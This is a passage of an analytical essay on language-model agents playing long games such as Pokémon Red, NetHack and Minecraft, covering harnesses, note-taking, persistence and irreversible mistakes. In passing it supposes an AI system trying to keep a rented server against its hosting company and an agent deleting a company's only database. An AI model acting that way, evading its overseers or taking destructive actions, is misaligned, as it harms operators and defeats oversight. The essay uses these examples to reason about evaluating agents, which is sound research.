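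Some of Claude's failures seem to have come from false notes. In the Cinnabar Mansion, Opus 4.5 could not work out which switch moved which barrier, and it wrote its wrong guesses down as facts. In Mt. Moon, an earlier Claude model decided that it could escape by letting its whole team faint, although fainting only returns the player to a Pokémon Center. *On getting unstuck* reports that Opus 4.7, when asked to explain such episodes, attributed them to false beliefs that Claude had written down and then treated as true. A model's explanation of another model's mistakes is weak evidence by itself, but a separate experiment produced a clear example. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run* describes a test of a different harness in which a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. The model relied on that note instead of the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until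 the run was abandoned.

A second model checking the first does not reliably prevent this. During Opus 4's run, none of the Pokémon on Claude's team could learn CUT, the move that fells trees. A commenter on Manifold noted that Claude was fighting a wild Oddish, which can learn CUT, when the critic model gave incorrect advice that it could not.

This kind of failure doesn't occur in the Atari work, because Go-Explore adds a place to its archive only after the character has been there. The archive can have gaps, but it never marks an open passage as closed. A language model can record a false conclusion in its notes, which can be worse than recording nothing.

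Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, walking around the top of Erika's gym. It repeatedly tried to pass through walls and cut through the roof, while the tree it needed to cut was in plain view. It eventually left to do something else, and when it came back 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

A curiosity bonus is designed to prevent this kind of repetition, because each visit to a place reduces the reward for the next. Claude had no such signal, so it could notice that it was repeating itself only if its context window or notes still showed the earlier attempts and it recognized them as failures. Later models were better at this. According to the write-up of Opus 4.7's win, the model was quicker than Opus 4.5 to abandon something that wasn't working, though perhaps a little more stubborn than Opus 4.6.

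**Lost goals and discoveries** are the failures closest to detachment, in which an agent loses track of promising places it has already reached. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, deleted its Mt. Moon notes. Opus 4.6 wrote down what a switch in Victory Road looked like, which helped it with the next puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its files.

Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 9,000 steps stuck in the Team Rocket Hideout, a failure that resembles detachment but had a different cause. The only way forward began at two sliding tiles just to its left. Claude stood beside them dozens of times but seems to have noticed them fewer than five times, because it knew its goal lay to the right. Better records of where it had been would not have helped, since it had rarely noticed the tiles, but a map marking the squares it had not yet tried might have helped.

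Several Claude models also lost progress by using DIG, a move that takes the player back to the entrance of a cave, when they were confused. This reset the puzzles they had already solved and left them with a long way back. The result is much like derailment, though in the Atari games random actions caused the loss and here the model chose to leave. Opus 4.7 couldn't use DIG because none of its creatures could learn it and it discarded the item that teaches the move. One commenter called this lucky. Another thought DIG would only have wasted time, since Opus 4.7's notes let it solve the same boulder puzzles again quickly.

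On its first visit to the Safari Zone, Opus 4.5 left behind the Gold Teeth, which the player trades for STRENGTH. This move pushes boulders, and nobody can cross Victory Road without it. The Gold Teeth are like the sword in *Zork I*, which earns nothing when the player picks it up but becomes essential later. An Atari agent has to discover such a link, but Opus 4.5 had mentioned STRENGTH earlier and still walked past the item needed to get it. It realised the mistake after finishing the Cinnabar Mansion and used its notes to get back to the right place quickly.

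That recovery would have been unlikely a year earlier, when models were much worse at taking notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two models after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had filled 31 files, mostly with what characters had said. Two of the files were nearly identical notes about caterpillar creatures. Opus 4.6 had three badges, ten files sorted into folders and a list of lessons from its failures. In one entry, it noted that it had tested a wall along its whole length and found it solid, which could save it from testing the wall again.

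Anthropic also describes a web search test in which successive models used the same setup and summarised their own history. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how much summarising the setup allowed, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Better searching may explain some of the increase, but Sonnet 4.5's result suggests that memory software helps little if the model can't judge what to keep.

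### Gemini's win and the effect of help

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, a year before Claude finished *Red*. It played on a separate stream, Gemini Plays Pokémon, with a more helpful harness that drew a map as Gemini explored and showed which squares the character could walk on. Gemini could also call on separate copies of the model, with their own instructions, to find routes and solve boulder puzzles.

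This help addressed several of the failures on Claude's stream. Gemini did not have to tell walls from floors by sight. The map correctly recorded where Gemini had been, and a mistaken note could not overwrite that record. Instructions to explore every area fully before doing anything else would probably have led Gemini onto the two tiles that Opus 4.5 kept ignoring.

The developer also improved the harness along the way by reading gameplay records and rewriting whatever had failed. The figures below come from several such projects.

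| Model | Game | Result | Steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first win | *Blue* | finished | 106,505 | 813 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second win | *Blue* | finished | 36,801 | 406 |
| GPT-5.1 | *Crystal* | finished | 9,454 | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | *Red* | still in Silph Co. | 48,854 | over 300 |

Gemini took almost two-thirds fewer steps in its second win than in its first, but both the model and the harness had changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 finished a longer and more complicated game in far less time, with a fairly simple harness that did include a map. All of these comparisons change more than one thing at once, because each of the three main developers had free access to only one company's models, and a full game costs too much for anyone to have run every model in every harness.

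*Continual Harness*, a paper on self-improving harnesses, comes closer to a controlled test. It compares the same models on *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald* with a minimal harness, one built by experts, and one that the agent improves as it plays. With the third, the agent starts with almost nothing and stops from time to time to rewrite its own instructions, skills and notes. It needed far fewer button presses than with the minimal harness, and closed most of the gap to the expert one. How much it gained depended on the model's ability. A good harness therefore makes a large difference, but a capable model can build much of it itself.

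The date when AI "beat Pokémon" therefore depends on how much help you allow. Gemini first won in May 2025 with a generous harness. It later won with progressively less help, and in about March 2026 it finished *Blue* without the map, the special copies for routes and boulders, or the information about walkable squares. It could still write its own programs to find routes, which Claude could not do. Claude won about two months later, so the gap with similar harnesses was much shorter than the year between their first wins. Gemini's much better vision at the time also explained part of the original gap.

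*Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes how Jev, a decision-making program that is not a language model, finished *Red* in under a week in September 2026. Jev picked from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. The list removed most of the work of seeing and controlling the game, and the coaching supplied what 3.7 Sonnet lacked when it failed to visit Bill. Jev's win shows how quickly an agent can finish when something else handles the places where it would get stuck, but it is little evidence of whether an agent can get unstuck alone.

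Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, from screenshots alone in June 2026. Planned Obsolescence puts the run at about 50 hours. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run* describes a later experiment with a harness that gave Fable 5 only the current screenshot and its own notes, and replaced its history with a summary every 20 turns. Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40, and the experiment ended at 2,000 turns.

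The replication also showed that models get help from remembering the game, and this help is harder to remove. Fable 5 had instructions not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon games, but at turn 78 it was already preparing for a rival to choose a particular creature and start a fight. Like every recent model, it had read walkthroughs in training. At one point in 2025, Gemini got further than Claude simply because it remembered that the way out of Cerulean City was behind a tree on the east side. Models seem to remember the plot and the rough location of important items, but not how to solve individual puzzles. Success at Pokémon is therefore better evidence that a model can carry out a long plan than that it can find its way in an unfamiliar place.

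### Did persistence do most of the work?

One viewer who followed Opus 4.5 to Victory Road concluded that persistence "does wonders". The viewer argued that a person with the same weaknesses would have given up, while Claude kept going for weeks until it stumbled on the answer. Claude's experience with the key card in Silph Co. supports this, as does its eventual success in the Cinnabar Mansion, which looked like luck.

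Persistence pays off under particular conditions. If each attempt at an obstacle has a probability *p* of success, independent of the others, the probability of getting past it within *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 1% chance per attempt, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of success. But repetition doesn't help if the chance per attempt is zero, and a false note can keep it at zero for as long as the model relies on the note. Failures must also do little lasting damage. In *Pokémon Red*, a player who loses a battle wakes up in a Pokémon Center with all badges and items intact, so Opus 4.5 could take 112,000 steps in one building and still continue. An AI system trying to keep a rented server would have far fewer attempts if the hosting company closed its account after the first suspicious payment.

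Persistence also can't explain the differences between models. The 3.7 Sonnet run that won three badges lasted over 200,000 steps, about as many as Opus 4.5 took to win all eight. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in roughly 30,000 steps, compared with about 200,000 for Opus 4.5, and did so before Hershey added the new visual tools. It then persisted in Victory Road for months without getting out.

Opus 4.7, the model that won, was in some ways less persistent. When it ran into difficulty in a dungeon, it often left to do something else, which helped it drop bad tactics but also wasted time. For example, it left a dark cave called Rock Tunnel to get a move that lights up the cave, although the harness already marked the walkable squares. A viewer who compared the records judged that it would have done better to stay.

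Planning improved somewhat. After narrowly losing the final battle, Opus 4.7 bought healing items before it tried again, and remembered to use them. But it still planned poorly by human standards. In one Victory Road puzzle, its notes and stored screenshots both showed a switch to the left, yet it took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder that way. Opus 4.5 got past its two worst obstacles through persistence. The later models owed their progress more to better vision, more accurate notes and a greater readiness to abandon a failed approach than to patience or long-range planning.

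## NetHack: a long game in which death is final

In *NetHack*, a character who dies stays dead and the next game starts in a different dungeon, so Opus 4.5's patience would not have saved it there. The game first appeared in 1987 and runs in a text terminal, which shows walls, monsters and objects as letters and symbols. An agent can therefore play it without interpreting pictures, a task that caused much trouble in *Pokémon Red*.

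### What a winning game requires

The player starts on the top floor of a dungeon with around 50 levels and has to bring back the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom. The player also has to complete a quest and collect several special items. As Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) explain in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, the player must take the amulet from a high priest, climb back up, cross a series of magical planes and offer the amulet on the right god's altar. The god then makes the character immortal, which is why players call winning "ascending".

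*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a set of game tests for language models, reports that a winning game lasts between 10,000 and 100,000 turns. The number of keystrokes can be much higher, since throwing a dagger takes three keys, for the command, the dagger and the direction.

*NetHack* hides much of the information the player needs. Players see only the parts of a level they have explored, and they have to discover most of the properties of the game's hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects. Paglieri and colleagues estimate that people take years to master the game without outside guides. Many enthusiasts read its source code to learn how it works.

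*NetHack* generates a new dungeon for every game. A language model's training data may include the fact that a certain monster turns people to stone, but it can't include the location of the stairs in a new dungeon. A walkthrough is much more useful in *Pokémon Red*, where the key card lies in the same room every time.

### Hand-written bots and learned agents

In 2021 NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, hosted a competition to win *NetHack* with any kind of program. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that 483 people or teams registered. The organisers ranked programs by how many games they won, then by their median score. In the final phase they ran each submission for 4,096 games and varied the starting character, so a program that could play only one kind of character would do badly.

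No program came close to winning a game. Symbolic bots, which follow rules written by hand, took the top three places. The top bot, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, little better than a beginner's. Games that humans win average 6.98 million points.

AutoAscend kept a record of every level it had visited and chose among strategies such as exploring, fighting and healing. A more urgent strategy could interrupt a less urgent one. If a monster appeared while the character was exploring, the program switched to fighting, and if the character was badly hurt, it switched to emergency healing. For food, it had three rules:

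1. Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
2. If there are none, eat stored rations when hungry.
3. If the character is fainting from hunger, pray for help, but wait at least 500 turns between prayers.

The best entry in the neural network track had a median score about a third of AutoAscend's, and it used its network only for fighting. Its designers wrote the rules for eating, exploring and managing equipment by hand. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the gap at more than four to one, perhaps because it compares AutoAscend with agents that used neural networks for everything.

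Piterbarg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by having networks learn from AutoAscend. They extended the bot's code to log which strategy it was following, and trained networks on the recorded games. Their best network beat earlier fully neural agents by 127% when it learned only from recordings, and by 25% when it could also practise in the game. Making the networks or the training data bigger was not enough on its own to match AutoAscend.

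Hambro and colleagues explain why *NetHack* is hard for agents to learn, and their reasons also apply to *Montezuma's Revenge*. The reward is sparse, the agent has 113 possible actions at each step, and it has to work out which of thousands of earlier choices led to a death. A programmer can skip most of this learning by copying a rule from the *NetHack* wiki into the code.

Caution did not solve the problem either. Some entrants kept their bots on the upper levels to protect weak characters from dangerous monsters. But starvation was a very common cause of death, probably in part because characters that stay near the top run out of food. A *NetHack* character has to keep taking risks to eat, whereas an agent in *Pitfall* could avoid losing points indefinitely by standing still.

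### Knowing a rule and applying it

Language models are trained on text about *NetHack*, which gives them the knowledge that the reinforcement learners lacked. Paglieri and colleagues found in 2024 that this hardly helped. They tested several models on six games, describing each scene in words and adding a text map for *NetHack*. OpenAI's o1-preview did best on *NetHack*, averaging 1.5% progress on a scale where 100% is a complete game.

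GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, often died from eating rotten food. When asked directly, it correctly answered that rotten food was very dangerous. Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap".

Answering a question about rotten food is easier than avoiding rotten food during play, because the question mentions the danger. The game doesn't show how old a corpse is, so a player whose character is hungry has to remember when the creature died, realise that the corpse's age matters, recall the rule about old corpses and decide to stay hungry longer. Any one of these steps can fail, and the same decision comes up many times in a game.

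Some of the gap may have come from the harness. It gave each model only its last 16 observations, so GPT-4o may have had no record of when a creature died. If a model gave an invalid command, the harness substituted a default action, such as doing nothing or walking north, which is risky next to a monster. But forgetting over a long game cannot be the whole explanation, because the same tests included short tasks built from parts of *NetHack*, and no model ever solved the box-pushing puzzles or the small quest.

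AutoAscend contained far less knowledge of the game than GPT-4o, but it did not have this problem because its code checked the food rules whenever the character might eat. A language model could perhaps avoid the problem in the same way, by writing a rule into a program that applies it every time.

### How GPT-6 Astra won

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won a complete game of *NetHack*. Kenny (2026) describes the run in *An LLM Beat NetHack* and believes it is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Astra played on Hardfought, a public server, as a dwarven Valkyrie (a strong fighter) named CodexDelver, and finished after 37,140 turns. It was Astra's third attempt, and Kenny says the first had come "pretty darn close".

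Kenny had been trying to get language models through the game since at least January 2026. By then he had built a harness and watched various models struggle in it. He was convinced that a win would need an interface designed with great care by a person. In the end Astra wrote its own harness, and Kenny did not write or read any of the code.

Astra's harness passed along the terminal text with some added structure, kept the model's memory in files instead of one enormous conversation, and used ordinary code for the tedious parts of play. Astra could also send several actions at once, which Kenny describes as "batching without blindly holding down a key". Sending twenty steps down a corridor in one command saves a lot of time, but it is safe only if the character stops when something dangerous appears. AutoAscend's interruptions stopped it for the same reason.

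Astra also had access to the game's source code, which was a considerable advantage, though many human players use it too. The code contains the exact rules for food, monsters and magic, but not the map of a particular dungeon, which the program generates when the game begins.

In 2019 a bot called SWAGGINZZZ won very quickly by using the game's source code to predict and manipulate its random numbers, as Ryan and colleagues recount. The developers soon blocked the method. The win relied on a software flaw and involved very little of the long, careful play that *NetHack* normally requires.

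Astra could look up the rules, so its win is weak evidence that an agent can discover the rules of an unfamiliar world. It is much stronger evidence against the first premise of the argument from games, that agents explore badly and forget. Astra had to explore a dungeon it had never seen, keep track of what it found and act on that knowledge for tens of thousands of turns.

Comparing the win with the 1.5% from 2024 doesn't show which change mattered most. Between the two tests, the model became more capable, its memory grew from 16 observations to a set of files, and it gained helper programs and the source code. The credit also can't be split neatly between model and harness, because Astra wrote the harness. Giving the older models Astra's software would show how much of the improvement it can provide to a weaker model.

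### Searching with the power to undo

Antithesis, the company where Ryan and colleagues work, sells a system for finding bugs in software. In November 2026 it announced that the system could find a winning path in nearly 80% of *NetHack* dungeons within five minutes. Among the dungeons it solved, the median time was under two minutes. Both figures are the company's own claims about its product.

The system grew out of fuzzing, which means running a program with huge numbers of varied inputs to see what happens. The system runs the program inside a deterministic simulated computer, so the same inputs always lead to the same result. A search can therefore return to any earlier moment in a game and try a different key. If the character dies, the search loses only the time spent on that branch.

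Because death is final, the risk from each level compounds. In a game with 50 levels, a weak player with an 80% chance of surviving each one would get through them all with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. A careful player with a 99% chance per level would do so with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

If both players can go back to the start of any level where they die, the weak player needs an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 tries per level, or about 63 in total, and the careful player needs about 51. The weak player takes only about a quarter more tries, even though it almost never wins with one life. A test that allows resets can therefore hide the difference that matters when mistakes are permanent.

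Resets also provide information. A player with one life who finds an unknown potion has to decide whether drinking it is worth the risk. A search can drink the potion, learn what it does, and then go back and decide whether to drink it. It can also avoid bad luck. If a monster's blow kills the character, the search can return to an earlier turn and try waiting or moving instead, until it finds a sequence in which the blow misses.

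Such a search produces a list of inputs that wins one particular game. The same inputs would fail in another dungeon, just as Go-Explore's recordings failed when anything in the game changed. Antithesis has therefore shown that a computer can quickly find a winning path through most dungeons, but not that an agent could win most of them with only one life.

But resets alone were not enough. Ryan began working on *NetHack* at Antithesis in 2020, and the announcement came six years later. Will Wilson, the company's chief executive, says they learned from the problem that strategy is important and curiosity rewards are necessary. In the present system, the user can describe part of a task and let search fill in the rest, and Wilson says capable AI agents can use it to win in as little as 30 seconds. The planning algorithm that scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* also had resets, but it had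 no useful guidance about what to try.

### What one win in three attempts shows

Astra has won one of three games, and three games are too few to estimate its reliability. An agent with only a 10% chance of winning each game would still win at least one of three 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). An agent with a 70% chance would lose its first two games 9% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval for Astra's win rate is about 1% to 91%.

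Even that interval assumes that the three games were equivalent trials. Astra kept its memory in files and wrote its own software, so lessons or repairs from the first two games may have made it more likely to win the third. There is also a selection effect, because people are more likely to blog about a win than a loss. Kenny's own earlier agents lost, and other people have presumably tried without success.

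The choice of character made the test easier. Hambro and colleagues found that programs usually scored higher with a Valkyrie than with a Healer or a Tourist. About 1 in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored above 30,000, nearly six times the program's median score across all characters. The 2021 competition varied the character to prevent programs from relying on an easy one, so Astra's win does not meet that competition's standard.

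Ryan and colleagues describe the wins by bots and AI agents so far, including Astra's, as narrow and dependent on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. They have a commercial reason to favour Antithesis in the comparison. They are right that Astra's character was beginner-friendly, but one winning game gives little basis for judging how much luck was involved. A better test would run the same agent, with its harness unchanged, in perhaps 100 new dungeons with a random character in each.

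A single win still refutes the claim that a language-model agent cannot finish a long game with no second life. Repeating random actions could not have produced this result, and a model that regularly ate rotten food would have died early. If Astra's true win rate against similar dungeons were one in three, it would make a fatal mistake about once in 34,000 turns. That would be remarkably careful play, but the agent would still be far too unreliable to trust with a single attempt.

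### Irreversible error as a test condition

Games differ greatly in how far a mistake sets the player back. Losing a battle in *Pokémon Red* is a small setback, and *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes agents that died 605 times and still won. Both games reward an agent that recovers well from failure. Death in *NetHack* is final, so an agent must also recognise a fatal mistake before making it.

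Some *NetHack* errors hurt an agent's chances long before the character dies. Prayer can save a starving character, but praying again too soon angers the god, so an agent that wastes a prayer may have no help when it needs it 300 turns later. An agent that keeps no record of its last prayer cannot tell whether praying is safe. Agents playing *Pokémon Red* show the same kind of memory failure, but in *NetHack* it can end the game.

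Death in NetHack is final only for the character. After each of its two lost games, Astra could start again with the same model, the same software and any files it had saved. Many real failures also combine a permanent loss with a chance to try again. An AI agent that deletes a company's only copy of a database can't undo the loss, but its developers can run the agent again somewhere else with better instructions.

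A researcher could measure how much an agent depends on undoing its mistakes by running it in many dungeons, both with a single life and with the option to restore an earlier save. Keeping the model, harness and characters the same would isolate the effect of restores. The researcher could then limit the agent to one restore, or five, and see how quickly its win rate rises. An agent that wins half its games with one life is ready for much riskier work than one that needs twenty restores to win as often.

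## Minecraft and full-length commercial games

Dying sets a player back more in *Minecraft* than in *Pokémon Red*, but less than in *NetHack*, where death is final. A player who dies comes back at the last bed they slept in but drops everything they were carrying, and the items disappear after five minutes. The game can continue, but one accident can destroy days of work. In the autumn of 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Google's models both had such accidents, and only Google's went on to win.

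*Minecraft* generates a new world of blocks for each game, and players dig, build and fight in it as they like. It does have an ending, which is to kill the Ender Dragon. That takes a long chain of steps:

1. Gather wood, stone and iron, and make tools.
2. Build a portal to the Nether, a second world full of lava.
3. Kill blazes in a Nether fortress for their rods, and tall creatures called Endermen for their pearls.
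4. Combine powder from the rods with the pearls to make Eyes of Ender.
5. Find the stronghold, an underground building, and fit up to twelve eyes into the portal there.
6. Go through to the End, a third world, and kill the dragon.

### GPT-6 Astra and the potatoes

In September 2026 Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, had GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours through ordinary computer controls and streamed the run on Twitch. IT之家's *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Astra built a semi-automatic farm for killing blazes and collected six blaze rods and three ender pearls. Six rods make twelve portions of powder, enough for every eye of ender, so Astra needed at most nine more pearls. It put its valuables in a wooden chest next to its bed. A creeper, a monster that explodes, then destroyed both.

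Astra discovered the loss only later, according to the Vals AI record quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. It stopped exploring and grew potatoes for hours while viewers urged it to get on with the game. It kept reminding itself to carry important items and never leave them in an unprotected chest. It mistook sugar cane for creepers and began telling itself that the tall green thing ahead was only sugar cane.

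Both articles describe Astra as dejected. IT之家 adds that researchers had not settled whether the model was simulating an emotion or performing worse after a setback. A simpler explanation would account for most of what viewers saw. A model's next action depends on the text in its context window, and after the explosion Astra kept adding warnings to that text. It could follow all of them by staying home and growing potatoes. Someone could test this explanation by deleting the warnings, restarting the agent from the same point and seeing whether it goes exploring again.

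Astra's rule about chests was correct, unlike the false notes that delayed Claude in *Pokémon Red*. But the rule covered only what to avoid, not how to get the rods and pearls back. That should have been much quicker the second time, since Astra knew where to find blazes and Endermen and the farm was probably still standing. Astra lost its items in the explosion, but it then failed to return to its goal and farmed potatoes for hours.

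On 15 September, a single agent running Claude Opus 5 killed the dragon in *Minecraft* on Normal difficulty, as Faldor and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Its developer had given it 37 high-level tools made for the game. Tom's Hardware reported the next day that Astra had got further in *Minecraft* than any AI system before it, but that claim was already out of date.

### How the Gemini agents played

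In October, Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind put a team of four agents running Gemini 4 Argon into a new world and told them to defeat the dragon. They gave the agents no strategy for the game and let them decide how to divide the work.

The agents saw no pictures and pressed no keys. Each controlled its character through Mineflayer, a free software library that lets a program read the game's data and order basic actions such as walking to a point, digging up a block or attacking. A turn went like this:

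1. The agent wrote a short JavaScript program, for example to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks.
2. Mineflayer ran the program until it finished or reached a time limit that the agent had set. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds.
3. The agent got text back, giving its position, health and belongings, what it had found, any error, and new chat messages from its teammates.
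4. It read the text, saved a note if it had learned something useful, and wrote the next program.

Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time. The agent spent the rest reading, thinking and writing code.

The four agents each kept private notes and also shared a common set. When an agent's history grew too long, compaction shortened it, much as in the *Pokémon* harnesses. Agents had instructions to note anything they would still need afterwards, including unfinished work and next steps.

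The programs also served as memory, because an agent could define a function once and use it in later programs. Nineteen minutes into the run, the agent playing as gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and explained how to avoid it. A helper function containing the fix appears in 655 of the team's 2,783 programs, and all four agents used it. An agent that calls a function with the rule built in doesn't have to remember the rule, which avoids the trouble GPT-4o had with rotten food in *NetHack*.

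### Finding the stronghold with two throws

A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, which gives the player a direction but no distance. Two throws from different places give two lines on the map, and the stronghold should be close to where they cross. If **P**₁ and **P**₂ are the places where the player stood, and **u**₁ and **u**₂ are arrows of length one pointing along the two flights, the lines cross where

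**P**₁ + *t*₁**u**₁ = **P**₂ + *t*₂**u**₂.

The unknowns are the distances *t*₁ and *t*₂. Each position has two map coordinates, so there are two equations, which are enough to find both distances unless the lines are parallel.

The agent playing as janesick wrote a program that threw an eye of ender and recorded its position every 50 milliseconds. The first throw started at (17.5, −164.5) and went in the direction (0.324, −0.946). After a second throw a few minutes later, the program calculated that the two lines crossed at (432, −1,376), about 1,280 metres along the first. The portal room was at (463, −1,406), about 43 metres from that estimate.

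Claude wandered around Silph Co. for tens of thousands of steps before it picked up the key card. Janesick barely had to search, because it could draw on knowledge of how eyes of ender behave and measure their flight exactly. Experienced players use the same method, so Janesick applied existing knowledge skilfully rather than discovering something new.

The team still had to carry the eyes 1.3 kilometres, and on the way the agent playing as auratian drowned while carrying all twelve. Auratian and janesick each sent the location of the eyes, and the time left to collect them, to bulicame, whose character was eight metres away. Bulicame recovered the full set about two and a half minutes before the game would have deleted it. Astra had nobody to tell it about the explosion or collect anything that survived.

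The team had lost important items before. Janesick burned to death carrying twelve portions of blaze powder, and a fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items. Getting powder home took more than six hours. After the Ghast attack, auratian posted a rule for the others, and two minutes later janesick posted the cause and a fix. Astra also made a rule after its loss, but the Gemini agents went back for more powder.

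### Fourteen hours with the dragon

The agents entered the End after 13 hours and 33 minutes and needed another 13 hours and 41 minutes to win. The dragon killed them 69 times. Between attempts, they read the dragon's internal state from the game's data and wrote rules for one another, such as "never wait on the platform where players arrive" and "approach only when the dragon is perched."

The dragon sometimes got stuck. The agents found that they could reset it by leaving the End, because the game unloads a world when nobody is in it. Dying was the quickest way out, since dead players respawn at their beds, so all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes.

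About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that the dragon kept returning to full health because ten crystals on top of tall stone pillars were healing it. Auratian also worked out that the team could destroy them without a pickaxe by stacking dirt beside a pillar to climb it, punching the crystal and digging back down by hand. The team had destroyed all ten by 26 hours and 34 minutes, and killed the dragon about 40 minutes later. Bulicame, which had 2.5 of its 20 health points left, struck the last blow.

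The standard advice in *Minecraft* guides is to destroy the crystals first. Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about the game in training, so it is odd that the team fought for more than seven hours before acting on this advice. The delay may be another gap between knowing a rule and applying it. The agents may also have known about the crystals but thought they couldn't reach them, which would explain why auratian's dirt pillars made such a difference. The interface could also have contributed, because a person sees a beam of light running from a crystal to the dragon, whereas an agent that receives only text learns about the crystals when its program queries the game for them.

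### How far one win goes

Faldor and colleagues disclose that their agents had help. The agents played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Mineflayer gave them access to blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, neither of which a human player can see, and an add-on planned routes around obstacles. Even with this help, 22% of the programs (about 610) ended in an error.

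They describe a single run, which was the first they launched, so they didn't pick one success from many failures. But one run is little evidence of reliability. With one win in one attempt, the standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. They estimate that the model calls up to the win would cost about $520 at Google's introductory price. Twenty more runs would therefore cost around $10,000 and would be well worth doing.

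The team had four players, so its 27 hours and 14 minutes come to about 109 player-hours, against 141 for Astra. The team was still much faster over the part of the game that both completed. It had blaze rods after 4 hours and 17 minutes and fifteen pearls after five and a half hours, or 22 player-hours. Astra took around a hundred hours to collect its six rods and three pearls.

### Lumine 2 and games played from the screen

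An agent can also play a long game the way a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse in real time. In November 2025, *Lumine* described an agent from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, that had trained on the role-playing game *Genshin Impact* and finished a five-hour storyline in it. A year later, *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reported that a new agent had finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a big-budget role-playing game set in a futuristic city, in 23.7 hours, and *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23 hours.

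Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, reports that a team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore built Lumine 2 from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained it on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. Five times a second, Lumine 2 receives a screenshot and chooses a keyboard or mouse action. It runs on the same consumer graphics card as the game.

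The agent's memory has two levels. One holds screenshots from the last 24 seconds, and the other holds the agent's reasoning from the past several minutes. At five screenshots a second, the first level covers 120 of the roughly 427,000 screenshots in the *Cyberpunk* run.

An agent that remembers only a few minutes can finish a story lasting a day, probably largely because the game keeps track of what the agent forgets. *Cyberpunk 2077* displays the current objective, marks the destination on a map and saves the player's progress, so Lumine 2 can see where to go next even if it has forgotten the previous several hours. *Pokémon Red* has no such marker, which is why a Claude model could get stuck for good when it never worked out that it had to talk to Bill. Finishing a 24-hour run therefore doesn't necessarily show that an agent can remember that much play.

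Zou reports that low-level control (aiming, steering and pressing the right key in time) is no longer the main limit. The recurring failures involve multimodal memory, here meaning memory for both images and text, and in-context learning, the ability to learn from recent experience during play without further training. These weaknesses resemble those Bradshaw saw in Claude in early 2025, but Lumine 2 is far smaller than frontier models, so its failures show the limits of this design rather than of AI agents in general.

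The agent also finished *Phantom Liberty*, an expansion to *Cyberpunk 2077* that was not in its training data. The story and places were new, but the controls, combat and objective markers were familiar. In most of the other games it tried, it made hours of progress without finishing. Faisal notes that the team published no success rates or retry counts. Retry counts matter in *Cyberpunk 2077* because a player who dies reloads a recent save, so an agent can attempt the same fight repeatedly.

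### Cheap failure, code and teamwork

| Agent | Game | How it played | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | *Minecraft* | ordinary computer controls | lost its key items and stalled; 141 hours in all |
| Claude Opus 5 | *Minecraft*, Normal | 37 supplied tools | won |
| Four Gemini 4 Argon agents | *Minecraft*, Easy | programs they wrote themselves | won in 27 hours 14 minutes |
| Lumine 2 | *Cyberpunk 2077* | screen, keyboard and mouse | finished in 23.7 hours |

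The Gemini team needed to be able to keep playing after a death. Its characters died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes each, and the team took 1 hour and 42 minutes just to open the first portal. The agents would no doubt have played more carefully with one life each, and some of the deaths were deliberate. But they learned to fight the dragon largely by losing to it, which they couldn't have done if their first deaths had been permanent. Being able to continue wasn't enough by itself, since Astra could also keep playing after its loss and grew potatoes.

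**Code as an interface** probably helped a great deal. It gave the Gemini agents exact information and let them hand routine work to a program and save lessons as functions. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen remains much harder. But the interface's effect can't be separated from those of model and team size, which also differed between the two runs, because nobody has run Gemini 4 Argon on *Minecraft* from the screen, or Astra with Mineflayer under the same rules. Astra's trouble wasn't a general inability to handle three-dimensional games, since the technology site tbreak reports that it finished *Portal*, a puzzle game, from screenshots and the player's coordinates. *Portal* paused while Astra thought, so about two hours of play took almost 24 hours. Its test chambers also come one after another, which leaves little chance of losing track of the goal.

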